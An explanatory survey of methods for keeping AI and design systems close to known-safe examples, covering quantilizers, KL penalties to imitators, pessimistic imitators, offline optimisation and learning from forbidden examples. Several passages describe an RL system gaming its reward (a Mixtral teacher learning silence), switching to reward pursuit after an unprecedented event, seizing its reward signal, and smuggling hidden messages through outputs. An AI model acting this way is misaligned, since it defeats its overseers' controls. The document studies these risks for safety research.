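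Σ f(x)c(x) ≤ 2ᵏ Σ b(x)c(x).

The expected harm therefore rises by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. At k = 10 the factor is 1,024, so if one natural design in a million does serious harm, at most about one new design in a thousand will. The bound holds even if nobody knows which designs are harmful or why, so it covers constraints that people never wrote down.

The calculation also shows why restricting a model to what a machine can make can be risky. If only one natural burrito in a million is printable, sampling only from the printable ones diverges from the natural distribution by about 20 bits, and the expected harm may rise a millionfold. Taylor imagines a case in which every printable burrito contains microscopic hostile machines. Even if a model gives such burritos a tiny probability, it will produce one every time once it is restricted to printable burritos.

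### Choosing from the better designs

A *quantilizer* uses the same allowance to look for good designs. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's paper on the idea, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the options in the natural distribution by score and picks at random from the best fraction q. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so k is at most log₂(1/q).

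Suppose engineers' usual practice would produce any of a million battery designs with equal probability, and one of these designs catches fire. A program that always picks the highest-scoring design will choose the dangerous one if it scores best, which could easily happen if the fault comes from leaving out an expensive safety part. A quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 picks at random from the 1,000 highest-scoring designs, so its chance of choosing the dangerous one is at most 1 in 1,000. It will usually miss the highest-scoring design, but each of its choices ranks in the top 0.1%.

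A million possible designs leave plenty of room for improvement. But the catalogue contains only chemistries A and B, so a quantilizer based on it can never select a design that uses any other chemistry.

### What the bound leaves open

Taylor recognised that a system might be confined to near copies of existing products. Every new method of making burritos produces burritos that older methods were unlikely to produce, and most of these burritos are harmless. Taylor saw no clear way to decide which departures are safe. For the batteries, b(C) and b(D) are both zero. Proposing either with any positive probability therefore takes infinitely many bits, so increasing the allowance will never admit D.

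The bound also depends on the harm rate of the natural distribution. If one recorded battery in 100 turns toxic after fifteen years, then at k = 10 the bound allows every new battery to turn toxic. An engineer who wants a useful guarantee has to know that the natural rate is well below one in 1,024, and she can't learn that from the catalogue.

Limiting harm also does not always limit the overall loss. Taylor considers *butterfly effects*, in which making one ordinary burrito changes later events unforeseeably. Suppose half of all natural burritos eventually do $1,000 of good and the other half do $1,000 of harm, so the average effect is zero. One bit is enough to pick only from the harmful half. The expected harm then rises from $500 to $1,000, the most the bound allows, but the average effect becomes a loss of $1,000. *When to use quantilization* treats such distant effects as a real difficulty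 for fully general, autonomous systems. It leaves open whether Taylor's assumptions fit more limited tasks, where a system may only have to do slightly better than a person.

Drawing many designs weakens the guarantee further. If a system makes 20 independent choices at one bit each, a particular combination can become about a million (2²⁰) times as likely as before. This matters when the combination is dangerous even though its parts are not, such as 20 harmless parts that together make a weapon. Taylor worried that a long series of burritos could reveal enough about f to pass on a dangerous message hidden in f, and suggested also limiting how unnatural the process that chooses f can be.

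Armstrong (2017), *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, describes a case in which the measure could favour the more dangerous product. A distant gamma-ray burst has raised the level of radioactive carbon-14 in all the food on Earth, so the system learns from its sample burritos that the higher level is a feature of burritos. By the time it starts cooking, the radiation has faded, and an ordinary burrito no longer matches the samples. Some of the samples also contain scraps of tin foil, which teaches the system that the amount of metal can vary. It could then fill its burritos with tiny metal machines that remove some of the ordinary carbon, bringing the share of carbon-14 back to the expected level. Allowing this reduces the measured unnaturalness.

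Taylor replied that burritos full of tiny machines would surely be very unnatural too. Armstrong agreed, but answered that the model had ruled out every ordinary burrito and had not ruled out these. He conceded that he might have chosen a better example. His case depends on a model that gives ordinary burritos zero probability because of carbon-14. A less certain model would give both kinds some probability, and the ordinary ones might well get more. Still, a catalogue can easily have an accidental feature like this. If every recorded battery contains a trace impurity from a mine that has since closed, a model might give a higher probability to a strange process that recreates the impurity than to the usual process without it.

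### Why an imitator is a weak anchor

Taylor's bound compares the system with the natural distribution, but a program normally has to learn that distribution from examples, and a careful learner seldom rules out what it has not seen. For example, Laplace's add-one smoothing gives C and D a probability of 1/1,004 each. A system that always proposes C is then only about 10 bits from the learned distribution, although the engineers who made the catalogue would never build C. Any limit on that distance loose enough to allow D also allows C. If every C battery burns, one in 1,004 designs drawn from the learned distribution catches fire. The bound allows the new system a rate 1,004 times as high, which means a fire every time.

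*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies a related problem in reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system to choose actions that earn a high reward. The reward usually captures only part of what people want, so developers, including many who build language models, often add a penalty for departing from an *imitator*, a model that predicts what trusted people would do. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the system from the imitator, which is the average of the log ratio whose largest value Taylor uses.

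The KL penalty has an advantage because it is infinite if the system ever takes an action to which the imitator gives zero probability. Cohen and colleagues show that total variation distance, another common measure, can be much worse. Under a limit on that distance, only the actions with the highest expected reward become more likely, even if the imitator is a perfect copy of the trusted person.

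Their main theorem concerns an imitator that, like Chater and Vitányi's ideal learner, considers every possible program and favours short ones. For any program that predicts the trusted people well, there is a second program that makes the same predictions until some event E occurs and then switches to pursuing the reward. If E has never happened, the records give no evidence for one program over the other, just as the battery catalogue gave none for the fire world over the neglect world.

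The imitator still gives the second program less weight, because it is longer. If the switch adds 100 bits to the program, its weight is smaller by a factor of at most 2¹⁰⁰. That factor can be very large, but the KL penalty uses its logarithm, so once E happens, the system can pursue the reward for as long as it runs at a total penalty of about 100 bits.

The theorem requires E to be unprecedented and is strongest when E is simple to describe. The limit on the penalty also includes the length of the shortest program for the reward and for a number related to the imitator's predictions. Under these conditions, some policy comes as close as one likes to the highest reward possible under the imitator's predictions without exceeding this limit. The theorem does not show that training will find such a policy, or that a high reward is harmful. Cohen and colleagues argue for the harm separately,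 for example because a capable system might get a permanently high reward by taking control of the reward signal.

Recording more of what trusted people do helps very little. As recordings accumulate, the simplest event that is still unprecedented becomes more complex, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions however large their training datasets are.

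They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model released in 2023. A copy of the model played a student, and an RL system based on the same model played the teacher. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies were in tone, and higher scores gave the teacher more reward. Each conversation had a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

The teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half of the maximum reward. The first few silences used most of the teacher's allowed divergence from the original model. After that, the original model predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000, and the researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 training conversations had a teacher who behaved like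 this. GPT-3.5 Turbo, another language model, preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat version's about 85% of the time and to the 20-nat version's 89% of the time.

Longer conversations did not make silence less frequent, even though the same budget had to cover more words. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about the total penalty rather than the penalty per word.

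The experiment supports the part of the argument that says an RL system can steer an imitator into simple behaviour that the people it imitates would hardly ever show. It does not test the whole theorem, because Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator and silence is simple for reasons other than earning a high reward. The results come from a handful of training runs, and the researchers discarded one of the 10-nat systems because it earned much less reward than the others.

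### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose using a more pessimistic imitator, already developed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). It keeps a set of the most plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks the person what to do.

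For example, suppose three models of a battery engineer remain plausible:

| Chemistry | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| B | 30% | 39.9% | 34% | 30% |
| C | 0% | 0.1% | 1% | 0% |

The imitator picks A 60% of the time and B 30% of the time, and asks the engineer the other 10%. It never picks C on its own, because under one plausible model the engineer would never pick it.

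If the true model of the engineer is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the engineer does, so a KL limit measured from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit measured from the engineer. The true model will stay in the set with high probability if it was among the initial candidates and the rule for dropping models is lenient enough. An ordinary Bayesian imitator gives some probability to the engineer building C after an unprecedented event, and an RL system can exploit this. The pessimistic imitator gives C zero probability as long as the set includes a model that rules C out.

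The imitator needs a person to answer its questions, though it asks fewer over time. In a simulated travel agency with about half a million possible models of the agent, it asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, most of which required no decision. No client left in any of 20 runs. But this was a toy problem with a relatively short list of models. The full method is impossible to compute in practice, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. They suggest comparing several trained models as a possible start, but are reluctant to rely on this where mistakes could be catastrophic without a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities.

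They also accept that keeping a system close to human behaviour may prevent it from reaching the best performance. In the battery example, asking the engineer for help will not add D to the proposals if she has never considered it. She would have to be willing to try something new, and the guarantee would then depend on how safely she does so.

### Design programs that avoid distant candidates

Engineers have developed similar methods for *offline optimisation*, which *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) describes as optimising an unknown function using only a fixed dataset. The dataset includes each design's measured score, which a catalogue does not. A program usually fits a *surrogate*, a model that predicts a new design's score, then searches for designs with high predicted scores. The best designs may lie where data are scarce, but the surrogate's errors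 are often large there. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025), a review of the field, lists the safe control of superintelligent systems as a future direction.

A wide search makes the errors worse, because the winning design is often one that the surrogate overrates. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, call this the "selection tax". If the errors average zero and have a typical size σ, the surrogate overestimates its top choice among N candidates by at most 2σ√(ln N) on average, under a mild condition on large errors. For a million candidates, this bound is about 7.4σ. They also show that a surrogate can fit the true scores almost perfectly overall and still pick the worst design.

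Conservative methods try to prevent such overestimates. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) restricts the search to wings within a set distance of their 20 nearest neighbours in the training data. SPADE, the method in Yang, Yuan and colleagues' *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026), discourages predictions far above the average score of a design's neighbours and requires more uncertainty for designs farther from those neighbours. The search then subtracts the uncertainty from the predicted score. As with density, what counts as "near" depends on how an engineer describes the design.

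Ma and Zhao give a checkable guarantee for the candidate with the highest predicted score out of N. If a surrogate overrates at most a fraction p of candidates by more than τ, that candidate's true score is no more than τ below its prediction with probability at least 1 − Np. With p = 1/10,000, this lower bound is 99% for a search of 100 candidates but falls to zero for a search of 10,000. They recommend testing the designs that the surrogate selects, because a random sample will usually miss the rare overrated designs that a search tends to pick.

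An experiment with antibodies provides good evidence for staying close. In *Safe model based optimization balancing exploration and reliability for protein sequence design* (2025), Takizawa, Mori and colleagues trained a surrogate model to predict how strongly an antibody would bind to its target. They made the top 48 antibodies from each of two searches, an ordinary one and one that penalised uncertain predictions, which kept it near the training data. Cells produced almost all of the antibodies from the penalised search, and five of these bound more strongly than any in the training data. Cells produced so little of the antibodies from the ordinary search that the researchers could not measure their binding.

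The surrogate predicted only binding, not whether cells could make the antibody. The penalty therefore helped the search avoid antibodies that cells could not make, even though its objective did not include that constraint. It worked because antibodies far from known ones usually fail, which researchers already knew from experience. It did not identify which distant antibodies would have been exceptions.

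Results on standard test problems are more mixed. Yang and colleagues compared 24 methods on six tasks, scoring each method by the best of its 128 proposed designs. The table shows results for plain search, which changes designs to raise their predicted scores, and for conservative objective models (COMs), an established method that lowers the predicted scores of designs found this way.

| Task | Best design in the data | Plain search | COMs |
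|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, a four-legged robot | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.878 |
| D'Kitty, another robot | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.929 |
| Superconducting material | 0.399 | 0.505 | 0.481 |
| Mix of training data for a language model | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.815 |
| DNA sequence of length 8 | 0.439 | 0.923 | 0.937 |
| DNA sequence of length 10 | 0.511 | 0.732 | 0.755 |

On the Ant task, every robot that plain search produced was worse than the best one in the data, while COMs improved on it considerably. On the language-model task, COMs did much worse than the best recorded mix, while plain search almost matched it. Plain search had a slightly better average rank than COMs across all six tasks, 14.0 against 15.3. SPADE had the best average rank, 2.8. Removing its distance penalty lowered its score on every task, though on three of them the difference was smaller than the standard errors.

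Scoring only the best of 128 designs favours bold methods, since the other 127 can fail without lowering the score. This suits a laboratory that can safely discard failed designs, but not a company whose failed designs cause house fires.

*SOO-Bench* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also measured how reliably methods improve on their data. In one task, a program had to plan a space mission with as little change in velocity as possible. The best recorded plan scored 152, where lower is better. CbAS, a cautious method that stays in a trusted region around the data, also scored 152, and it only matched the best recorded plan on the other three missions in the main comparison too. CCDDEA, an evolutionary method, did far worse, averaging about 59,000. ARCOO, which takes smaller steps when it estimates a higher risk, reached 47, and CMA-ES, a general-purpose search method with no special safeguard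 against distant designs, reached 39. Staying close to the data avoided a very bad plan on this task, but ARCOO and CMA-ES also avoided one while being less cautious, and they found much better plans.

Distance from the data can also be a poor guide to whether a design satisfies its constraints. The bicycle frame with a break in its structure is forbidden, yet it is nearly identical to a permitted one. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Offline Black-Box Optimization via Risk Evaluation and Management*, therefore estimate the two risks separately. Their program moves quickly away from designs that are near the data but seem infeasible. It also backs away from distant designs that seem feasible, because its estimate of feasibility is less reliable far from the data. It would probably still avoid D, but it could learn to avoid a forbidden design that closely resembles A. To estimate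 the risk of breaking a constraint, it needs a dataset that includes designs labelled infeasible.

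## How much do examples of forbidden designs help?

Only an example of a forbidden design can show that a guess about the permitted set is too large, because positive examples can only show that it is too small. A few examples of forbidden designs can therefore help more than thousands of extra positive ones. They tend to help most when they closely resemble permitted designs, and they reveal little about kinds of design nobody has tested.

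### How a model learns what to avoid

A GAN normally has one network that generates designs and a second that distinguishes them from real ones. In *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data*, Regenwetter and colleagues instead had the second network classify designs as permitted examples, forbidden examples, or generated designs. The first network is trained to produce designs that the second classifies as permitted examples.

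The second network also learns, in effect, how common permitted examples are in each region compared with forbidden ones. Suppose a region holds 2% of the permitted examples and 40% of the forbidden ones. A model trained only on permitted examples would place 2% of its designs there. The new model also learns that forbidden examples are 20 times as concentrated there, so it avoids most of the region.

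An older method groups forbidden examples with generated designs. It often produces only a few kinds of design, because the model avoids everything near a boundary. Regenwetter and colleagues added a reward for variety to prevent this. In one test, doubling the weight of the reward made the output match the data better but raised the share of forbidden designs from 0.7% to 2.0%.

They compared positive and negative examples on two artificial problems where each design is a point on a flat chart. In the first, the points form six clusters, each with a forbidden hole at its centre. In the second, the points are spread evenly except inside a grid of forbidden circles. The table shows how much of the output was forbidden with the variety reward turned off.

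| Training examples | Clusters with holes | Grid of circles |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 positive | 10.7% | 6.0% |
| 4,000 positive | 11.6% | 3.2% |
| 16,000 positive | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| 4,000 positive and 1,000 negative | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 positive and 4,000 negative | 0.5% | 0.6% |

On the first problem, 16 times as many positive examples did not reduce the share of forbidden designs, while 1,000 negative examples cut it by about four fifths. On the second, raising the number of positive examples from 1,000 to 4,000 nearly halved the share, but adding another 12,000 did not reduce it further.

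Regenwetter and Ahmed (2024), in *From Positive to Negative*, got similar results with a simpler method. A model trained on 500 positive and 500 negative examples produced between a third and an eighth as many forbidden points as one trained on 2,000 positives. Extra positives helped here too, on one problem. The forbidden share fell from 2.0% with 500 positives to 0.8% with 2,000.

Unlike the battery catalogue, these problems have positive examples from every part of the permitted region. This makes them easier, because any large gap must be forbidden, and an ideal model with enough positive data would find the forbidden regions without negative examples. The negative examples only made up for limited data and a small network, since the charts had no unexplored regions to distinguish from forbidden ones.

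### Twelve engineering tasks

Regenwetter and colleagues then tried both methods on twelve engineering tasks. The figures are again the share of output that was forbidden, averaged over seven training runs.

| Task | Positives only | Older method with negatives | New method with negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-bar truss | 0.32% | 0.00% | 0.34% |
| Gearbox | 0.33% | 0.02% | 0.07% |
| Concrete beam | 1.03% | 0.16% | 1.14% |
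| Pressure vessel | 1.30% | 0.11% | 0.95% |
| Compression spring | 1.49% | 0.77% | 1.06% |
| Material properties | 1.54% | 1.12% | 0.63% |
| Welded beam | 1.74% | 0.67% | 0.53% |
| Cantilever beam | 4.16% | 2.51% | 3.00% |
| Bicycle frame | 4.77% | 2.85% | 5.46% |
| Car in a side impact | 4.78% | 1.92% | 3.84% |
| Heat exchanger | 5.35% | 3.77% | 3.68% |
| Ship hull | 93.97% | 93.54% | 92.05% |

Each method that used examples of forbidden designs did significantly better than the positive-only model on eight of the twelve tasks. The older method more often had the lowest share of forbidden designs, while the new one produced more varied designs.

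The results for ship hulls are the most disappointing. Although the training data included 20,000 forbidden hulls as well as 30,000 permitted ones, about 92% of the hulls the new method generated were forbidden. The improvement of two percentage points was statistically significant but would hardly matter to a shipbuilder.

Another way to use negatives is to train a separate classifier on allowed and forbidden examples, then discard any generated design it rejects. On the two artificial problems, this cut the share of forbidden designs to below 0.1%. The method is slow when most generated designs are forbidden. Regenwetter and colleagues estimate that one acceptable ship hull would take about 33 calls to the generator and classifier on average, and at least 222 in one case out of a thousand.

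The choice of negatives also matters. In a further test, models drew load-bearing structures in which all the material has to be connected. A model trained only on connected structures left loose pieces in 33% of its drawings. The new method cut this to 18% with negatives that people had made by adding loose patches to the drawings, and to 15% with negatives taken from the first model's failures, which probably looked more like real structures. The choice mattered far more for the older method, which left loose pieces in 28% of drawings with the first kind of negative and 16% with the second.

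### Who identified the forbidden designs?

To collect the first model's failures, the researchers needed a program that could detect loose pieces. The twelve engineering tasks relied on similar checks. For ten of them, the researchers had the constraints as formulas or tables, so they drew random designs and sorted them into 1,000 permitted and 1,000 forbidden ones. The concrete rule came from the American Concrete Institute, and the car task followed a European crash-test procedure. The bicycle and ship datasets came with their own checks.

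Somebody had therefore written down each constraint, or a program to test it, before the model saw any negatives. The experiments show that a model can learn a known rule from examples without seeing the formula. This is useful when a check is too slow to run on every new design. It does not help with a constraint that nobody has thought of, because the checks would not test for it. A battery that turns toxic after fifteen years would count as a positive example if nobody had thought to check for that.

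Once engineers have written the rules, examples of forbidden designs are often plentiful. *MiDShip* (2026) presents a dataset of ship cargo holds in which none of 6,020 random designs met all 25 constraints, and the average design broke 13. Such designs are probably less informative than ones that break a single constraint, because they don't show which violation matters or where the limit lies.

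Later engineering papers have taken up the idea cautiously. *GenISys* cites the ship-hull work as a reason to keep infeasible designs and their labels. *GLUE* (2025) calls labelled negatives "a partial remedy", and *GenPFN* (2026) notes that methods for steering a model towards acceptable designs depend on how well the evaluated designs support that steering.

### Near misses in language models

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found an even larger gap between the two kinds of example. They trained one copy of a small language model, Mistral-7B, to give correct answers to school science questions and another copy to give wrong ones. For each multiple-choice question, they picked the option with the highest ratio of the first copy's probability to the second's.

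One question is which substance is a compound. Suppose the first copy gives "salt water" a probability of 35% and "table salt" 30%, so on its own it would wrongly choose salt water. If the second copy gives them 40% and 10%, the ratios of the first copy's probabilities to the second's are about 0.9 for salt water and 3 for table salt, and the pair correctly chooses table salt.

The original model answered 60% of the test questions correctly. Training on 6,615 correct answers raised this to 66%, and adding the copy trained on the same number of wrong answers raised it to 81%. Most of the gain came early. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 percentage points, while doubling the correct answers added less than one point on average. Results were similar when the first copy had no extra training. Gains were also large with two other models and on a second test, which involved completing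 descriptions of everyday events.

The most useful wrong answers were near misses, meaning wrong options from the same question. Wrong answers to other science questions helped less. Even text from an unrelated test, such as "is playing the piano", brought accuracy to about 70%.

Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few hundred wrong answers cannot contain the facts needed for the test, so the model must have known them already. Training on mistakes taught it to tell correct answers from plausible wrong ones. It may also have taught the model how wrong options in these tests tend to sound, which would not help a battery designer. The method was tested only on choosing between given options, because the pair of copies cannot easily write its own answers.

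If their explanation is right, near misses could help a language model apply what it has read about battery fires. They would help less with chemistry D, which is safe but untried, if the model has read nothing relevant to its safety.

### Learning from failed experiments

Failed experiments can supply negatives even when nobody has written down a rule, because a reaction can fail without anyone knowing why. *Scaling Science* (2026) calls unreported failures "dark data". It describes a model that learned from a laboratory's past attempts to grow crystals in hot water, including the failures. The conditions the model recommended worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions that experts chose. This comparison doesn't measure how much the failures helped, because it doesn't include the same model trained only on successes.

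*Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction* (Science Advances, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on both successful and unsuccessful reactions. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that the model reached 58.6% accuracy with 22 successful reactions and 748 artificially generated negatives. Ordinary training on the 22 successes alone gave 54.9%, no better than the starting model. It also reports that with 220 successes, ordinary training on the successes alone did better than reinforcement learning with the same 748 negatives added. IBM Research's *How to make AI models more accurate* accordingly presents the method as a tool for laboratories with many failures and few successes.

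Records of failures can be as lopsided as records of successes. *Agentic AI Scientists* also describes a reaction type in which almost 45,000 of the 75,600 recorded reactions used the same reagent. When researchers reproduced that imbalance in their training data, prediction errors rose by about 30%. A few thousand varied examples reduced the errors substantially.

Chemists have since tried two ways to make up for the missing negative examples. *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) adds artificial negatives to published records, which improved predictions for two families of reactions. However, an artificial negative is a guess, because a reaction that nobody reported may still work.

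The other way is to run the missing experiments. *Scaling High-Throughput Experimentation Unlocks Robust Reaction-Outcome Prediction* trained models on automated screening of up to 100,000 reactions of one class. In a test on a widely used reaction, the models were set to find half of the reactions that worked, and 87.1% of their choices were right, compared with 60.8% for chemists with PhD-level training.

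General-purpose language models are still bad at predicting failure. *Crucible* (2026) tested models on chemistry research tasks. For reactions with yields below 20%, only one of 140 predictions came within ten percentage points of the measured yield. One model considered whether an additive might disable the catalyst, dismissed the idea as speculative, and predicted a yield of 80%, when the measured yield was 0.5%. Such overestimates may come from training on a literature that mostly reports successes, but they could have other causes.

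A failed experiment is also weaker evidence than a label of "forbidden". The same reaction might work at another temperature.

### Asking about one design at a time

A learner may be able to ask whether a particular design is permitted instead of waiting for someone to record a failure. Learning theorists call this a *membership query*. Valiant's original model allowed these queries, on the condition that the learner never accepts a forbidden design.

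Hanneke and colleagues worked out when learning is possible in this model if the design space is finite. Roughly, for any set of positive examples, there must be a short series of questions whose answers rule out every candidate set that leaves out any of the examples. If the candidates are temperature ranges, two questions are enough, because any range that includes the coldest and hottest recorded batteries also includes all those between them. The series must be short because a learner with unlimited questions could ask about every design. With 30 yes-or-no features, that would take about a billion questions.

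Half-planes cannot be learned from positive examples alone, but Hanneke and colleagues prove that a learner can learn them with surprisingly few queries. In the earlier example of batteries spaced around a circle on a chart of temperature against voltage, the learner can draw a triangle around the circle and ask whether its three corners are permitted. If all three are, every battery on the circle is too, because no straight line can separate a battery on the circle from all three corners. If a corner is forbidden, the learner has to ask more questions to find the line.

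Queries don't help much when any one design could be the forbidden one. Suppose at most one of a million designs is forbidden. After 1,000 positive examples and 1,000 queries all answered "permitted", the learner has confirmed at most 2,000 designs as permitted. Any of the others could be forbidden, so a learner that must never accept a forbidden design has to reject at least 99.8% of the list.

### When the test is dangerous

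In Valiant's model, every question is equally easy to answer, but finding out whether a battery is permitted may mean trying to set it on fire. The most informative questions can also be the riskiest to answer. At least one corner of the triangle must be twice as far from the centre of the circle as any recorded battery.

Suppose engineers know that a cell is safe at 40°C and burns at 104°C, and they want to find the highest whole number of degrees at which it is safe. The fastest method is to test the middle of the remaining range each time, but in the worst case every test starts a fire. They can have fewer fires if they accept more tests:

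| Most fires they will accept | Tests needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 1 | 63 |
| 0 | They cannot find the limit |

Testers who are allowed one fire have to raise the temperature one degree at a time, and if no fires are allowed, they can run only tests whose results they already know.

A laboratory can make a query cheaper by containing the damage. If a new chemistry has a 10% chance of burning, and a fire costs $20,000 in a blast chamber or $5 million in a customer's house, the expected fire damage is $2,000 in the chamber and $500,000 in the house. But some failures can't be contained. Nobody could safely build a machine to find out whether it strips the oxygen from the air. Engineers would have to rely on a simulation or an expert's opinion, and either could miss the same constraint the engineers missed.

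Tests also give less information than the queries in Valiant's model, which show whether a design satisfies every constraint. For example, a puncture test shows only whether a cell burns when punctured, and a cell that passes may still turn toxic in fifteen years.

### Why a stream of warnings is not enough

Suppose engineers never have to run a dangerous test because someone else eventually reports every dangerous design. Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026) studied a version of this problem in *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*. The learner receives two streams of examples, one of things it should be able to produce and one of harmful things. The streams may overlap, and the safe set is everything in the first that is not in the second. For batteries, the first stream would list designs that work and the second would list dangerous ones.

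They proved that no learner can identify the safe set for every pair of collections. Their proof uses whole numbers, but three endless series of working batteries can illustrate it. The red batteries are all safe and the black ones are all dangerous. The blue ones are numbered, and either none of them, the first few, or all of them are dangerous.

An adversary reports only black batteries as dangerous until the learner guesses that every blue one is safe. It then reports blue battery 1, waits until the learner guesses that the blue ones from number 2 onwards are safe, reports number 2, and so on. If the learner ever fails to make the expected guess, the adversary reports no more blue batteries, and the learner never identifies the safe set. Otherwise every blue battery is dangerous, and the learner has guessed wrong infinitely many times.

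Knowing that a battery works never establishes that it is safe. A blue battery without a warning may be harmless, or its warning may not have arrived yet. As described earlier, an auditor can succeed when every design eventually appears with a final label, but here only the dangerous designs get one.

Showing a learner some of the forbidden designs can increase what it can identify. If at most one design on an infinite list is forbidden, positive examples cannot establish whether there is a forbidden design or which one it is. A learner that is also warned about forbidden designs can guess that nothing is forbidden until a warning arrives, and it will be wrong only until then. Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that a partial set of negative examples does not help in this way, but their theorem shows only that some collections still cannot be identified.

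They also proved that generating safe items is at least as hard as identifying a set in Gold's game. A generator that could solve every safe-generation problem would let a learner compare any two candidate sets by presenting the first as the working designs and the second as the dangerous ones. If the generator could find nothing safe to propose, the first set would lie inside the second. The learner could then sort its candidates, guess the smallest that fits, and so identify collections that Gold proved no learner can identify.

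Much of this difficulty comes from cases where few or no safe designs remain. If every possible pair of sets leaves infinitely many safe designs, a learner can eventually propose only safe ones by assuming that few designs work and many are dangerous. Anastasopoulos and colleagues therefore suggest that safe generation is achievable when harm is defined narrowly, but that a very broad definition may leave nothing safe to generate.

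### Recorded fires settle C but not D

If a fire brigade keeps reporting fires in punctured C batteries, an engineer can be confident that C is forbidden. Since C shares an electrolyte with A, the fires also disprove her earlier assumption that batteries with the same electrolyte are either all permitted or all forbidden. Examples of safe batteries alone could not have disproved that assumption, however many she had.

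The fire reports are equally likely whether D is safe or dangerous, unless she has some reason to link D to the chemistry that caught fire. If the catalogue lacks 20 chemistries, reports of fires with one of them halve the number of possible permitted sets but leave the other 19 as uncertain as before.

A model trained on the catalogue and the fire reports must still classify D. Regenwetter and colleagues' method compares the density of permitted examples with the density of forbidden ones. For D, both are zero, so the ratio is undefined and the network's answer depends on its inductive bias. Because C runs 200°C hotter than A or B, the network may learn to reject designs that run hot. It would then accept D, which runs at the same temperature as B. That happens to be right, but the network would also accept D if D's unfamiliar electrolyte were poisonous.

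Some methods have a more explicit default. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Positive-Unlabeled Diffusion Models for Preventing Sensitive Data Generation*, train an image generator on a large unlabelled collection and a small set of unwanted pictures. If a share β of the collection is unwanted, then

(1 − β) × wanted distribution = whole collection − β × unwanted distribution.

If we apply this to the earlier list of 66,000 possible cells and treat the 500 C cells as the unwanted set, the A, B and D cells remain. The model would propose a D cell about once in every 131 designs, whether or not D cells are safe. The closure rule, given the same fire reports, would never propose one.

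Takahashi and colleagues can manage with few unwanted examples because they expect unwanted pictures to be less varied than ordinary ones. The opposite is probably true of machines, which can fail in far more ways than they can work. Even a long list of fires, leaks and explosions may therefore omit whatever is wrong with the next new chemistry. To find out about D, somebody has to build and test a few cells, or find evidence about its ingredients that isn't in the catalogue or the fire reports.
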